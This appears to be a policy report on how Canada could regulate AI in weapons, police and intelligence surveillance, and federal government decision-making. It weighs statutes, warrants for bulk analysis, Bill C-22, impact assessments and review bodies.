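The broadest option is a statutory requirement for meaningful human control over the use of force. It would cover weapons not yet invented because it would regulate the decision to use force rather than the technology. Nishtha Gupta, a public policy student at the University of British Columbia, proposed a requirement of this kind in *Policy Options* in 2025. Under her proposal, a person would decide on every potentially lethal action, with enough time and information to stop it. The difficulty is deciding how much time and information is enough.

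Parliament could instead ban particular systems, as it has done with chemical weapons, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. The statute on anti-personnel mines makes it a crime to lay, develop, acquire, possess or transfer them, and it applies to anyone in Canada and to members of the forces anywhere in the world. All three statutes carry penalties of up to $500,000 and five years in prison. A ban gives soldiers and manufacturers a clear rule, and it forbids building the weapons as well as using them. But prohibited AI weapons would be harder to recognise than mines, because a software update can quickly turn a permitted drone into a prohibited one.

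Mandatory testing would address that problem. The law could require the forces to test a system in the conditions where they expect to use it, and to suspend its approval after any major change to the model, the sensors, the types of target or the area of operations. For minor updates, technicians could rerun a fixed set of tests and refer the system to the lawyers only if the results got worse, so that the lawyers would not have to review every software patch. Gupta also wants suppliers to hand over event logs and a record of model versions when something goes wrong, and the government could require this in its contracts. Requiring a new review after major changes is probably the easiest of these reforms, because the department could start it by internal directive while Parliament debated a bill. Testing would not, however, prevent the forces from using an approved weapon recklessly.

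Parliament could also require an annual report on the number of reviews, the kinds of systems approved, any exceptions granted and any serious failures. Without it, members of Parliament would have little way of knowing whether the other rules were working, although the report would not prevent misuse by itself.

### Is a policy enough?

Canada's allies have mostly chosen policies over statutes. The best known is US Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It requires designers of autonomous weapons to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban these weapons, but senior officials must approve some of them before development and again before use. Certain defensive systems are exempt from this review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it for urgent military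 need. The directive also requires new tests if machine learning changes how a system operates.

The British Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. It covers all AI in defence, including decision-support tools that a weapon review might miss, and requires each major defence organisation to make a senior officer responsible for AI. Japan's defence ministry followed in June 2025 with guidelines for research and development. Under these guidelines, officials sort projects by risk, check the legality of the riskier ones and refuse to develop lethal weapons that operate without human involvement. That refusal is stricter than American policy, but the guidelines cover only the development of equipment, not its use in combat.

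These documents contain more technical detail than a statute could sensibly include, and officials can revise them as the technology changes. That flexibility is also a weakness, because the organisation that has to follow the rules can rewrite or waive them. Hegseth changed the Pentagon's terms for AI contracts with a memorandum in January 2026. Canada's promise of a human in the loop is stricter on paper than Directive 3000.09, but it has less force because it appears in a strategy rather than an order.

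A sensible statute would set the basic rule, the penalties and the reporting duty, and leave testing methods to a directive. The defence minister could then change how the forces measure error rates, but would need Parliament's consent to abandon human control.

### One clause applied to three systems

The basic rule is harder to write than it sounds. A human-control clause might read:

> No member of the Canadian Armed Forces may use a weapon system that selects and attacks targets unless a person has identified the particular target, has had enough time and information to judge whether the attack is lawful, and can call it off after launch.

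The clause would allow an operator to attack a truck with a loitering munition, a drone that dives into its target, if the operator picks out the truck on the drone's video and can stop the dive. It would prohibit sending the same drone to attack anything its software recognises as artillery, because nobody would have identified the particular target. Since legality depends on how soldiers use the drone, a check at the time of purchase cannot establish whether they will comply. The clause would also put Canadian forces at a disadvantage, because when jamming cuts the radio link, a Canadian drone would have to abandon its attack while an enemy's could continue.

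The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia shows why the wording matters. Its operators reportedly chose a gas station. If that counts as the target, they met the first condition, but they would still have broken the rule because apparently nobody could call the drone off. Gupta's suggested ban covers weapons that select and attack *human* targets without a human decision, so it might not have covered this drone, whose software was looking for propane tanks.

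Canada's Halifax-class frigates carry the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles automatically. A sailor turns it on and can turn it off, but nobody identifies each missile, because there are only seconds to react. The clause would prohibit this automatic mode, though almost nobody wants that. Parliament could exempt systems that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles, shells and drones, provided a person supervises them and can switch them off.

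The exemption should stay narrow, because an automatic system that fires only at missiles is safe only if it can tell a missile from an aircraft. During the Iraq war in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Patriot system had misidentified the Tornado as a missile.

The clause does not cover target-ranking tools at all. Such a tool produces a list, and a person then orders an attack with an ordinary bomb, so no weapon has selected a target. Yet these tools may be where AI affects civilians most. Gupta cites reports that Lavender misidentified people in about 10 percent of cases. At that rate, a list of 1,000 names would contain about 100 mistakes, and an officer with 20 seconds per name would probably miss many of them.

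Parliament could close the gap with a second sentence: *Where software has proposed a target, the person approving the attack must first verify it using information other than the software's own assessment, and record how they did so.* That would rule out the review process reported in Gaza unless somebody had already checked the names. Analysts could still start from a ranked list. An officer could fill in the record without verifying the target, so investigators would need to compare a sample of the records with the underlying intelligence.

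### Objections to a statute

Canada can start legislating on autonomous weapons without a perfect definition of them. States have argued over the definition for years, and some officials would rather wait for the treaty talks to settle it. But Canada's law on anti-personnel mines already describes a weapon by what sets it off, which is the presence, proximity or contact of a person. A mine is, in effect, a very simple machine that attacks without further human decision. Deciding which automatic systems to permit is harder, but Parliament could list those exemptions in an autonomous weapons Act and require a vote to add more.

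A second objection is constitutional. The federal cabinet can send troops abroad under Crown powers without Parliament's approval, and ministers may see a human-control law as an intrusion on that authority. But a rule on how soldiers use a weapon would still leave cabinet free to decide where to send them. Parliament can also limit Crown powers by statute, and the laws on mines and cluster munitions already restrict what Canadian forces may do in the field. The real obstacle is political, because a majority government has little reason to limit its own choices.

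Secrecy is a better reason to limit what the forces publish than to avoid reporting altogether. An enemy who learned a drone's error rate in fog could choose to attack in fog, but would learn much less from a report that the forces had reviewed six systems and granted one exception. A more detailed report could go to the National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians, whose members have security clearances, but the prime minister can remove sensitive material from the committee's public reports and a minister can block some of its reviews.

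The argument that required checks would be too slow is strong for missile defence and weak for many other uses. A frigate's crew may have seconds to stop a missile, but there is more time to check a building because it does not move. In the reported American strike on an Iranian school, the alleged problem was outdated data, which a slower check might have caught. Mobile rocket launchers and other targets that appear only briefly fall between these cases. A Canadian commander who had to verify each one would sometimes lose the chance to attack, and an enemy launcher that escapes may kill people too. Supporters of a statute should admit this drawback, which is a reason to prepare the checks in advance, with trained staff and up-to-date maps, and perhaps to accept a quicker check for military equipment in areas without civilians.

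The objection that is hardest for Canada to answer is that such laws could weaken interoperability, the ability of allied forces to fight together. Canadian forces rarely fight a major war alone. In NORAD, the joint command that defends North American airspace, Canadians and Americans work in the same operations centres. The Department of National Defence expects AI to be part of NORAD's modernisation. A Canadian rule that the Americans don't share could slow the command down or lead the Americans to deny Canadians access to some of their systems.

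Canada already has rules for working with allies that use weapons it bans. The mines law protects Canadian soldiers from prosecution when they join operations with a country that uses mines, as long as they do not actively assist in the prohibited activity. They also may not ask for the protection of an ally's mines, even indirectly. Disarmament groups criticised the broader exceptions in the cluster munitions law, which let Canadians serving with an ally direct some operations that may involve the weapons. In 2015, the Chief of the Defence Staff tightened the rules by barring military members from transporting cluster munitions or training with them. NATO coalitions can also accommodate national limits. During air campaigns, Canada has assigned a "red card holder", an officer who can refuse a target on the country's behalf.

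A human-control law could borrow all of this, but Canadian forces would find it harder to tell when the law applied. A pilot can see a cluster bomb and refuse to carry it, whereas a target proposed by an ally's software may arrive as a set of coordinates that looks the same as one chosen by a human analyst. The red card holder can apply Canadian law only if the ally discloses how it found the target. Canada would therefore have to get its partners to agree to label targets proposed by software and describe what checks a person has made. The Americans might refuse, or might label everything as checked. Canadian officers would then have to verify the targets themselves or decline to strike them. In NORAD the conflict would be smaller, because the missile-defence exemption would cover incoming cruise missiles and fighter pilots already identify unknown aircraft by eye.

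## Laws that would limit police and intelligence surveillance

Canada regulates surveillance much more closely than it regulates military AI. Judges have supervised police wiretaps since the 1970s, and each intelligence agency has a statute that sets out what it may gather and who must approve it. But Parliament wrote most of these rules when gathering information was the hard part. The rules put far fewer limits on what an agency does with information it already holds, and AI makes the most difference there.

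### Who has to approve surveillance

Section 8 of the *Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms*, which is part of the constitution, protects everyone against "unreasonable search or seizure". Legally, police conduct a search when they intrude on a reasonable expectation of privacy, and they generally need a judge's approval first. In *R. v. Bykovets* (2024), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled 5–4 that asking a company for an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, is a search because police can use the address to build a detailed picture of someone's life online.

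Under the *Criminal Code*, an officer seeking an ordinary search warrant must show a judge reasonable grounds to *believe* that there has been an offence and that the search will produce evidence of it. Some less intrusive orders, such as those for records of the numbers a phone has contacted, require only reasonable grounds to *suspect*. For a wiretap, police usually also have to show that other methods have failed or would probably fail.

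The *Privacy Act* allows a federal institution to collect personal information that relates directly to one of its programs or activities, without showing that it needs the information. The institution must then use the information for the original purpose or a consistent one, unless the information is publicly available. The Privacy Commissioner can investigate a breach and recommend changes, but cannot order an institution to make them.

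CSIS needs a Federal Court warrant for its most intrusive methods. It must also follow separate rules for *datasets*, large electronic collections that include personal information about people with no direct link to a threat. Parliament added these rules in 2019, after the Federal Court found that CSIS had illegally kept data about such people for years. CSIS can keep a dataset that is mainly about Canadians only if a Federal Court judge approves. To keep a foreign dataset, CSIS needs approval from the minister, or someone the minister designates, and then from the Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge who reviews certain national security decisions before they take effect.

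CSE gets its main approvals from the defence minister, who can authorise foreign intelligence collection for up to a year at a time. The authorisation takes effect only if the Intelligence Commissioner finds the minister's conclusions reasonable, including those about protecting Canadians' privacy. Because the commissioner can block an authorisation, he has more power than a body that reviews an operation afterwards. But he cannot reject reasonable conclusions just because he would have reached different ones. CSE's offensive and defensive cyber operations also do not need his approval.

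### What AI can do with data already collected

Suppose a police force buys a year of phone location records from an advertising broker. The records identify each phone by a number and contain no names. Software finds where each phone is overnight and matches the address to a property register to find a likely name. It then lists the people who visited a cancer clinic, a mosque or a union office, and works out who met whom. The force now has private facts about thousands of people that it could otherwise have learned only by following them, and it got them without tapping a phone or entering a home.

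An analyst could already do this for one person, but AI makes it practical for a whole city. Language models extend it to written material and can be used, for example, to infer someone's politics from ten years of posts. Some of these inferences will be wrong, but they can still affect how an officer treats the person.

Section 8 might cover some of this. In *Bykovets* the court considered what an IP address could reveal, not just the number itself, and a judge could reason the same way about location records. But courts usually settle these questions when a prosecutor tries to use the evidence at trial. Most intelligence work never reaches a trial, and people rarely learn that an agency has analysed their data, so they rarely get the chance to challenge it.

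The CSIS rules come closest to regulating analysis directly. They define "exploitation" of a dataset as computational analysis to obtain intelligence that would not otherwise be apparent, a definition that fits AI analysis well. Only designated employees may exploit Canadian and foreign datasets, and only as far as strictly necessary. But once a judge has let CSIS keep a dataset, CSIS can run many analyses without going back to court. The rules for publicly available datasets are also weaker.

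The definition of "publicly available" therefore matters. In CSE's statute, the term includes information that anyone can buy, but excludes information in which a Canadian or a person in Canada has a reasonable expectation of privacy. Location records from a broker could plausibly be included or excluded, and the agency's own lawyers decide first. NSIRA found a risk that CSIS had breached section 8 by using publicly available location data without a warrant.

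### Clearview and phone hacking

The RCMP's use of Clearview AI shows that the *Privacy Act* does little to restrict police when they get data from a company. RCMP staff made hundreds of searches, and the force could not satisfactorily account for most of them. The force rejected the Privacy Commissioner's finding against it, arguing that the Act did not require it to check whether a supplier had gathered data lawfully. The Commissioner could not compel the force to accept his view, so he urged Parliament to make the duty explicit.

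In 2021 the RCMP set up the vetting program it had promised. In 2024 the commissioner found that the RCMP had similarly failed to check the supplier of Babel X, a commercial service that searches social media and other online sources, so the problem evidently went beyond one company. The International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group, a coalition of 45 Canadian organisations, asks in its *People's Consultation on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) what other tools agencies have used without the public knowing. It says the agencies have become more open about their interest in AI but have not revealed specifically how they use it.

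The RCMP also breaks into phones and computers with what it calls *on-device investigative tools*. These can copy messages and photographs and secretly turn on a microphone or camera. The force disclosed this in June 2022 in answer to a question from a member of Parliament, and later said it had used the tools on 49 devices in 32 investigations since 2017. The Privacy Commissioner had not received a privacy assessment and learned of the tools from the news. The RCMP had started drafting one only in 2021.

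Unlike the Clearview searches, these intrusions had a judge's approval. The targets were few, and police had to explain why they suspected them. But there was no public debate about whether police should have such a powerful tool, and no independent check of the tool itself. A House of Commons committee studied the matter in 2022 and recommended making privacy assessments a legal duty, but Parliament has not added that duty to the *Privacy Act*. The same committee had called for a moratorium on police facial recognition unless a court approved its use or the Privacy Commissioner was consulted, but the government did not impose one.

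### The lawful access bill

ABLawg's *Decrypting Bill C-22, Part III* (2026) defines *lawful access* as the legal powers that police use to search private places and information. The government first tried to expand these powers in June 2025 with Bill C-2. After strong opposition to letting police demand information without a warrant, it introduced a revised version, Bill C-22, on 12 March 2026, according to the Parliament of Canada's *An Act respecting lawful access* (2026). Bill C-22 would require police to get a court order for most of the information that they could have demanded without one under C-2, according to Fasken's *The Government of Canada Introduces Bill C-22* (2026).

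Part 1 of the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-22, An Act respecting lawful access* (2026), in the version that passed in June, would let police ask a telecommunications company without a warrant whether it serves a particular person or account. To learn the customer's name, address and devices, police would need a judge's order, which would require only reasonable grounds to suspect an offence. A judge could also let police keep tracking a suspect who switches to a new phone, without another warrant.

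Part 2 would let Cabinet require classes of "core providers" to build the technical means to hand over data and to keep *metadata*, the information about a communication other than its content, for up to six months. Companies would not have to keep the content of messages, web browsing histories or social media activity. But metadata can include where a phone was. Michael Geist, a University of Ottawa law professor and a leading critic of the bill, reports in *Doubling Down on Metadata* (2026) that officials gave cell tower signals as an example of data they want kept even if a company doesn't keep it today.

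The Government of Canada (2026) says that Part 2 gives police and CSIS no new authority to intercept communications or obtain information. The text supports this, but Part 2 would create large stores of data that do not exist now. Six months of location data about millions of people would make bulk analysis worthwhile. Police would still need legal authority to get the data, but how well that requirement protected people would depend on how broad an order a judge was willing to sign.

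The public safety minister could order an individual company to do anything that cabinet can require of core providers, but only with the Intelligence Commissioner's approval. Cabinet's own regulations would not need that approval, so rules that could cover a whole industry would face a weaker independent check than an order to a single company.

None of the bill's rules on access or retention mentions AI, but two would affect its use. One states that police need no warrant to obtain and act on information "available to the public", a phrase it does not define. Police could cite this rule when they buy a data broker's records or search copied photographs, although the Charter would still apply. The other would let a judge issue a warrant to examine data on a computer that police already have. It was not written for searches of large databases, since it covers a specified computer and evidence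 of an offence, but it would let a judge authorise the examination of data separately from its seizure.

Philippe Dufresne, the Privacy Commissioner, asked senators to define "publicly available information" more clearly in Bill C-22 (BetaKit, *Privacy commissioner says Bill C-22 must change to protect Canadians*). He also wanted every obligation under the bill to be necessary and proportionate. The House had passed the bill on 18 June after a motion that restricted debate (Song and Graham 2026, *Bill C-22*), so the Senate studied it more closely.

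The Senate's national security committee approved 11 of 19 amendments in two days of voting that ended on 25 November. Geist counts only three that passed over the objections of the bill's sponsor. One added the "necessary and proportionate" requirement and passed by 10 votes to 2, another tightened the definition of a "systemic vulnerability" that companies cannot be forced to create, and the third required an annual report on orders for customer information. An amendment to limit retention to metadata that companies already collect failed, and a motion to reopen the question failed in a 6–6 tie.

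Public Safety Minister Gary Anandasangaree rejected the new reporting duties, apparently on 4 December. HeadTopics' *Gary Anandasangaree Rejects Key Senate Amendments to Bill C-22*, a summary of a newspaper report, says he accepted several other changes, including one that would stop Ottawa from forcing companies to install government surveillance tools in their systems. The summary doesn't give his decision on the "necessary and proportionate" requirement. The House was due to debate his response the following week. If the Senate stops insisting on the rejected amendments, the bill could become law before the holiday break, and most of the police powers in Part 1 would take effect 180 days later.

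### The privacy bill

The government tabled a separate privacy bill, C-36, on 15 June 2026. It would give people a right to ask companies to delete their data and require companies to explain how they use automated systems to make predictions about individuals. But it would not apply to government institutions, according to Mondaq's *Federal Bill Aimed At Strengthening Privacy Rights Of Canadians*. The bill does not contain the words "artificial intelligence", according to Global News' *Liberals introduce privacy reform bill amid concerns over AI, data use*, and officials say regulations will deal with the subject later.

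C-36 could still reduce surveillance indirectly by limiting what data brokers can gather and sell. The maximum fine would be $25 million or 5 percent of a company's global revenue, whichever is greater. But the bill would let companies collect and disclose some personal information without consent if they have a "legitimate interest", and brokers would probably try to rely on that.

The bill would also transfer oversight of companies from the Privacy Commissioner to a new commission, according to Mondaq's *Ottawa Tables Long-awaited Federal Privacy Reform Legislation*. In the Clearview affair, the Privacy Commissioner investigated the company and then the police force that bought its service. Under C-36, the two offices would have to share evidence and agree on what the law requires, or both could more easily miss a similar case.

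### Why most of the flags would be wrong

The strongest practical reason to limit bulk analysis is that even a very accurate system flags mostly the wrong people when its targets are rare. Suppose an agency scans 40 million people, about the population of Canada, for 1,000 real targets, using software that detects 99 percent of the targets and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of everyone else. The software would flag 990 targets and about 40,000 other people.

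It correctly flags 990 people and misses 10. But 0.1 percent of the other 39,999,000 people is about 40,000. The agency therefore has roughly 41,000 names, and only about 2.4 percent of them are right. In general, if *p* is the share of people who are targets, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is:

$$\frac{pd}{pd+(1-p)f}$$

Changing the assumptions one at a time shows which of them matter.

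| Scan | Correct flags | False flags | Share correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original example | 990 | about 40,000 | 2.4% |
| Detection rate raised to 100% | 1,000 | about 40,000 | 2.4% |
| False-alarm rate cut to 0.001% | 990 | about 400 | 71% |
| Only 10,000 people scanned, including 100 targets | 99 | about 10 | 91% |

Better detection barely helps, because the result depends on the false-alarm rate and on how rare the targets are. The software in the last row is the same as in the first, but it works far better because investigators had a reason to look at that group before they ran the scan. Requiring grounds for suspicion, as a traditional warrant does, therefore makes the tool more accurate as well as protecting privacy.

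The original figures probably overstate the software's accuracy. An agency looking for future terrorists has few confirmed cases to test it on, so it could not easily establish a 99 percent detection rate. Errors may also be more common for some people, such as those who share a name with a suspect or often send money to relatives in a conflict zone. If the agency repeats the scan every month, it may wrongly flag new people each time.

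A second check can clear most of the innocent people flagged if it uses different evidence. An independent test with the same error rates as the first would leave about 980 real targets and only 40 innocent people. But an analyst who rereads the data that triggered the flag will tend to repeat the error. Checking the original list at two hours per name would also take about 82,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 45 people.

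A flag is still useful, because it raises the chance that someone is a target from 1 in 40,000 to about 1 in 41. That could justify a quick look at records the agency already holds, but it would not justify searching the person's home or putting them on a no-fly list. The law should therefore regulate what officers do with a flag as well as whether they may run the scan.

### A warrant for bulk analysis

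Parliament could require a judge's approval before police or intelligence agencies carry out bulk analysis. In its application, the agency would state the datasets, the purpose, the number of people affected, the tested error rates and what would happen to anyone flagged. The judge could approve a narrower search or order the agency to discard the results about everyone else.

An ordinary warrant would not work, because the agency cannot show grounds to suspect 40 million people. The judge would instead have to decide whether the search is necessary and proportionate. Canadian judges have some experience with this question. In 2014, police investigating jewellery robberies in Ontario obtained orders for the records of every phone that had used certain cell towers. The orders would have covered more than 40,000 people. An Ontario judge ruled in 2016 that they breached section 8 because they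 went far beyond what the investigation needed, and told police to make narrower requests.

Britain requires its intelligence agencies to have a warrant to keep and examine *bulk personal datasets*, which are mostly about people of no interest to the agencies. A minister issues the warrant, and a judicial commissioner must approve it. In 2024, the British Parliament created a lighter procedure for data in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. Canada would face pressure for a similar exception, which could cover a lot of data, including purchased location records.

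A detective who sorts a spreadsheet of 200 witnesses should not need a warrant, and neither should CSE when it scans government networks for malicious code. Parliament could exclude those activities from the definition and require a warrant when software infers sensitive facts, such as movements, associations or beliefs, about people not already under suspicion. Agencies would have to argue borderline cases before a judge.

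### Live facial recognition

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watch list. No Canadian statute deals with it specifically. In December 2025 the Edmonton police began testing body cameras that compared faces with a list of about 7,000 people.

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act generally forbids police to use "real-time" remote biometric identification in public places. It allows an exception when the use is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

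- to look for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- to find a suspect in certain serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even then, a member state must first pass a law that permits it, and a court or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data. Police may not use the software's match as the only basis for a decision that harms someone.

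The exceptions are broad enough that a determined government could use the technology fairly often. The ban also covers only live identification, so police who run the same search on recorded footage face looser rules. Because the Act excludes national security, it leaves intelligence services to national law. Article 5 nevertheless gives Canada useful wording, including a ban on building face databases by indiscriminately copying images from the internet, as Clearview did. It also bans predicting, solely from a profile or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime.

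Canada should put limits on police surveillance in the *Criminal Code*. The *Privacy Act* binds the RCMP but not municipal or provincial forces such as the Edmonton police, while rules for criminal investigations in the Code would apply to all of them.

### Bought data, deletion and notice

The simplest rule for commercial data would require agencies to get a warrant to buy any information they would need a warrant to compel. The US House of Representatives passed a bill along these lines in 2024, but the Senate did not. The constitution restricts police more than companies because police can arrest people, and their mistakes can deprive people of their liberty. This supports applying the rule to police even though, as they could reasonably object, advertisers and even hostile states can buy the same records.

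A rule on buying data would not cover data that a company gives away. C-22 confirms that police may receive and act on information that someone lawfully holds and gives them without being asked. Parliament could require police to get a judge's approval before analysing such data in bulk, however they obtained it.

Deleting records limits the harm from a search that should not have happened and stops agencies from using old data for new purposes. The law could require an agency to delete within days any records that produced no match, and to delete wrong matches as soon as an investigator clears the person. The requirement would have to cover copies and lists of results as well. Deleting records may not remove everything a model has already learned from them, so the law should require separate approval for using them in training.

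Notice lets people challenge what an agency did to them. C-22 already requires police who get a warrant to examine a computer to give a copy to the suspect and the computer's owner, though a judge can waive this requirement or delay it by up to three years at a time. Writing to all 40,000 people whom a scan wrongly flagged would be expensive and might alarm them needlessly. A better rule would require the agency to notify anyone it questioned, searched or put on a list because of the software, once notice would no longer endanger an investigation.

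### The agencies' case and their critics

Police say that crime has moved onto services they cannot search quickly enough. The government points to a wave of extortion threats sent through the encrypted service WhatsApp, according to The Korea Times' *Canada pushing controversial bill on personal data access* (2026). A spokesman for Anandasangaree said that Canada is the only G7 or Five Eyes country without lawful access legislation. This is true only in the narrow sense that Canada has no general law requiring companies to build the technical means to comply with warrants and production orders. Canadian police have long been able to get both.

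The case for police use of AI is stronger than it appears from the debate over C-22. Police who seize a suspect's computers may have millions of files to go through. Software can find the few images that show an abused child without officers having to look at the rest, which can also make the search less intrusive. When a search is lawful and has a clear target, requiring officers to do it by hand doesn't give anyone more protection.

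That argument doesn't explain why police oppose limits on collecting data about everyone else. Geist's *No Compromise* (2026) reports that law enforcement groups rejected both a "necessary and proportionate" standard and a shorter retention period. An RCMP assistant commissioner told senators it was "problematic" for a provider to say that collecting metadata did not fit its business model. Investigators sometimes need old records to trace a crime that nobody reported at first, and they cannot know in advance whose they will need. But the same reasoning would justify keeping almost anything about anyone, so something else has to set the limit.

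More than 20 civil society groups, including Amnesty International, called C-22 "an impending catastrophe" in a letter to Carney. Matt Hatfield of OpenMedia, a digital rights group, objected to keeping a "filing cabinet" on millions of people who aren't suspected of a crime. ICLMG wants AI law to cover police and intelligence agencies, with no national security exemption and with a regulator independent of the industry department. It also wants the law to recognise harm to groups, because a biased tool can single out a whole community even if each error looks minor.

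ICLMG is right that secrecy makes independent rules more necessary, but allowing no exemptions would be hard to defend if it meant publishing how CSE detects foreign spies. Parliament could apply the same limits to the intelligence agencies and let a judge or the Intelligence Commissioner check compliance in private.

### Would regulating AI widen surveillance?

The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group, argues that state ownership or heavy regulation of AI could itself give the government access to people's private conversations with chatbots, the Western Standard reports. Nigel Hannaford, the newspaper's retired opinion editor, wrote the group's report in response to calls for tighter control after the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. He warns that people who think the state is watching will avoid asking about sensitive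 subjects, and that officials could shape the answers a model gives.

A safety law that required AI companies to keep every conversation, or to report worrying ones to police, would create a new source of surveillance data. Bill C-22 could also apply to AI companies, because it defines an electronic service broadly enough to include a chatbot. The bill bans requiring companies to retain content, which should cover the text of conversations. But times of use, account details and locations could still reveal a good deal, and police could seek an order for conversations that a company had kept for its own reasons.

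A warrant requirement for bulk analysis would restrict what the state can do without giving it new access to anyone's data. Hannaford wants strict warrant rules and opposes C-22's metadata retention, so on those points he agrees with civil liberties groups that want much more regulation of AI companies. Parliament could address much of his concern by barring safety regulators from passing users' conversations to police without a court order, and by ruling out any general duty to store them.

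## Impact assessments, public registers and independent review

Parliament may take years to pass new limits on military AI or bulk analysis, but the government already has ways to check its AI without banning anything. Federal departments must assess some systems before using them and list many in a public register, and outside bodies can review the security agencies' past activities. These checks are strongest for civilian services such as benefits and visas, and weaker for defence and intelligence.

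### How a department scores its own system

The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that sets management rules for the federal government, introduced its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019. The directive covers software that makes or supports an *administrative decision*, meaning one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. It applies even if an officer makes the final decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives examples such as a tool that summarises an applicant's file for an officer, and facial recognition that flags people for extra scrutiny.

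If the immigration department wanted a language model to summarise visa applicants' files, staff would fill in an online questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, at the start of the design phase. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, including whether the system uses personal information, whether it can explain its outputs and whether the department could reverse a bad decision. Another 41 questions, worth up to 75 points, cover what the department has done about the risks, such as checking its data for bias or keeping an audit trail.

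If the visa tool gets 90 risk points, or 53 percent of the maximum, it is rated Level III, "high impact", on a four-level scale. But a department that earns at least 80 percent of the mitigation points can take 15 percent off its risk score. That would lower the visa tool's score to 76.5 points, or 45 percent, which is Level II.

The level determines what the department must do next. These are three of the duties in the edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* that preceded amendments in June 2025:

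| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| A person makes the final decision | Not required | Not required | Required | Required |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

Under these rules, the drop to Level II would mean that the department no longer needed a person to make the final decision on a visa or its top official to approve the tool. The discount rewards departments for taking precautions, but it also lets a department that takes enough other precautions skip the most important one, having a person decide.

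The secretariat also tells staff to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer. A department that knows little about how a foreign supplier trained its model could therefore get a lower risk score than one that built its own model and knows its faults.

Staff must repeat the assessment before the system goes into use, publish the result and update it when the system changes. Departments assess their own systems. Levels II to IV call for expert review, but a department can instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

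### The national security exclusion

The 2021 edition of the directive stated that it "does not apply to any National Security Systems" (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, 2021). A later edition omits that sentence, but section 6.3 of the Policy on Service and Digital, the broader policy behind the directive, still excludes these systems. The government's scope guide, dated June 2025, describes them as a broad category with varying levels of risk and classification. It advises but does not require departments that use them for administrative decisions to follow every part of the directive that would not harm national security.

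Because the exclusion depends on the type of system, two offices could do similar work under different rules. The directive applies when the immigration department uses a model to summarise an applicant's file, but not when CSIS uses a similar model to summarise intelligence about the same applicant, if the CSIS tool counts as a national security system. Yet the CSIS summary could do the applicant more harm, and he is less likely to see it.

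The directive applies to the Department of National Defence but not to the Canadian Armed Forces, which are not a "department" under the *Financial Administration Act*. Extending it to the Forces would probably have little effect on military operations, because its drafters had in mind decisions about "clients" rather than the choice of targets.

In Castanet's *How Canadian agencies are embracing AI tools to defend national security*, a CSIS spokesman said that the agency voluntarily puts the AI tools it is considering through an algorithmic impact assessment and that people always review the output. The agency planned to test AI in 2026 for transcribing audio, translating and examining documents. If CSIS can assess these tools by choice, secrecy may justify withholding some of the results, but not exempting the agency from the assessment.

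### What departments put in the AI register

In November 2025 Canada published its first government-wide register of federal AI systems. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 organisations. They recorded who used each system, who built it and whether it used personal information. They then coded the descriptions by hand to see what departments had written about data, uncertainty, training and the judgement left to staff. Because they studied only the register entries, their results measure the quality of the government's descriptions and can't show how well the AI works. The coding also involved interpretation, and they did not measure agreement between coders.

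Government employees were the intended users of about 86 percent of the systems in the register. About 21 percent used personal information, and for another 24 percent departments did not specify the data practices. Departments wrote a good deal about efficiency and technical features, but much less about errors, staff training or what officers should do with a result. The Canada Border Services Agency, for example, listed a name-matching tool that flags high-risk travellers and goods. The tool draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system, but the agency disclosed almost nothing about how officers review the matches. It is unclear from the entry whether a match leads to an automatic search or just a second look.

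The federal government has more than 200 departments and agencies, so most have no entry in the register, though some may not use AI. Das and colleagues also found no entry for Chinook, a tool that the immigration department uses to process visa applications, and could not tell whether the department had left it out or listed it under another name. The department has said that Chinook does not use AI, which would explain its absence. But software can shape thousands of decisions whether or not it counts as AI, so the definition of AI affects which of these tools the register covers.

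The researchers also cite a finding that only 4 percent of 303 automated government tools had a publicly available assessment. Some of the others may not have needed one, because the directive requires assessments only for tools that support administrative decisions.

Outside vendors built 38 percent of the registered systems, and departments built 43 percent themselves. Microsoft supplied 46 systems, roughly three in ten of those from vendors. These figures probably understate Canada's dependence on foreign companies, because a chatbot built by a department can run on a model or cloud service that the department rents from one of them.

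### What the reviewers can demand to see

NSIRA can review any federal department's activities related to national security or intelligence. It has a legal right to see all information the department holds, including classified and legally privileged material, except *cabinet confidences*, which are records of ministers' private deliberations. It can also order agencies to study their own conduct. CityNews' *Spy watchdog urges stronger measures to avoid Canadian complicity in torture abroad* (2026) reports that NSIRA directed CSIS, the RCMP, National Defence and two other departments to study how they share information with countries at war. But NSIRA's findings and recommendations are not binding.

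The National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians (NSICOP) usually looks at broader questions, such as whether the agencies have the right laws and resources. Its access is narrower than NSIRA's. Besides cabinet confidences, it cannot see information that would identify confidential sources, or material directly related to an active police investigation that may lead to a prosecution. A minister can also withhold some sensitive operational information. NSICOP, too, can only recommend changes. In September 2026, it was studying Canada's ability to gather intelligence overseas (The Canadian Press, *Intelligence committee scrutinize Canada’s ability to spy overseas*, 2026).

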